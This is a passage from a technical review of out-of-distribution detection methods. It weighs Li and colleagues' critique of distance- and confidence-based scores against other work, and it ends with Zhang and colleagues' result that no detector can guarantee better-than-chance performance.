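The explanations so far assume that unfamiliar inputs usually produce unusual features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this assumption unjustified. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. They argue that no new score can fix this, because neither distance from the training features nor uncertainty about the label is the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

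They make two arguments against distance. The first is that ID and OOD features can coincide. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with an accuracy of 95%, and used dogs as OOD data. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much ID and OOD features overlap in ImageNet models by training a linear classifier to separate them, using labelled examples of both, and testing it on new examples. They treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 100% as an error that no feature-based method can avoid. Even for a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the shortfall was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of images from new classes.

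A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, so this isn't a strict limit. If a linear classifier can reach an AUROC near 95%, the features contain most of the information needed for detection, and the difficulty is finding it without OOD examples.

That difficulty is Li and colleagues' second argument. When they used OOD data to choose the best principal directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions depended on which OOD data they used. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. This agrees with the earlier, mixed evidence on the residual.

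A better estimate of the feature density may not solve the problem. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to the ID data got steadily worse while detection got better. When the replacement is complete, the distance is Euclidean, which is the version related to the maximum logit under neural collapse.

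Their one-dimensional example shows that a perfect density can be the wrong score. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true ID density decreases equally on both sides of 0 and gives an AUROC of 85.5% as a score. A Gaussian model with its mean far to the left fits the data very poorly, but it ranks inputs from left to right, as the likelihood ratio does, and its AUROC is 92.1%. The density score is 14.5 points short of a perfect AUROC, and more than 6 of those points are not due to overlap between the ID and OOD distributions.

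In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue instead that density models of images assign higher densities to OOD images because they estimate the density badly. Both problems can occur. Better estimation would fix the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe, but it couldn't improve a density that is already exact.

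### The case against confidence

Confidence scores depend on the features, so they also fail when a new input has the same features as a familiar one. Li and colleagues identify two more errors that are specific to confidence. A familiar input can get low confidence because it is ambiguous, and a new input can get high confidence because it looks like a clear example of a known class.

For the first error, they selected ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several labels. These images are ID by definition, but their average uncertainty was much higher than that of other ID images. The AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Distance-based scores don't necessarily have this problem, since photographs of two classes looked less OOD under the Mahalanobis score on the ResNet-50 of Guille-Escuret and colleagues.

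For the second error, they found that confidence couldn't distinguish striped textures from ImageNet photographs. Because they picked a single class of textures, this shows that the error exists but not how common it is. In their broader test of 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 was over 60% with several confidence scores. These detectors therefore accepted most OOD inputs, but a score unrelated to novelty would accept 95% of them. The result is more consistent with the modest regularity that Pearce and colleagues describe than with the claim that confidence measures the wrong thing entirely.

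On text, the results were close to that worst case. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and a model that can still do the task there should be confident. The SNLI result therefore looks more like successful generalisation than failed detection.

Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies. Giving OOD inputs their own class worked only for test inputs similar to the training outliers. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as outliers could detect bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved results on most of the semantic-shift tests but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

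Another remedy is to average over many plausible settings of the network's parameters and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement vanishes with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse.

But the ranking can survive when all the values shrink. In Bayesian linear regression with many training examples N, the uncertainty about the output at h is approximately proportional to

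hᵀM⁻¹h / N,

where M is the average of hhᵀ over the training features. More data lowers this uncertainty for every input without changing the order. It is a quadratic term like Q, the part of the Gaussian distance that the softmax discards. The MSP of an averaged prediction mixes this term with ordinary label uncertainty, so the term loses its influence as N grows. The objection therefore applies to that score, and not to every measure of disagreement.

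The best reply to the general argument is that a detector can work without measuring novelty directly, as long as what it measures usually changes when an input is new. Li and colleagues concede that extensive pre-training on many classes generally helps, as the filtering account and the familiarity hypothesis would predict. The two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest, since Pearce and colleagues estimated that overlapping features, the first failure that Li and colleagues describe, cause more errors than overconfident extrapolation does.

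### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. For any detector whose scores never tie, the OOD inputs could be a random sample from the half of the ID distribution that scores highest. A random ID input would then score higher than a random OOD input only a quarter of the time, giving an AUROC of 25%.

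If we exclude those inputs because we don't consider them OOD, we are already making an assumption about which OOD distributions matter. The theorem applies to distance-based, confidence-based and evidential scores, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also doesn't rule out reliable detection of a restricted kind of input, such as photographs of objects from new classes.

Each score works well when its own assumption about OOD inputs holds. The maximum logit works if OOD inputs lack the features of every known class, and a density score works if OOD features fall where training features are rare. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability, like the ideal discriminator, depends on the OOD distribution, so their proposal also needs an assumption about OOD inputs.
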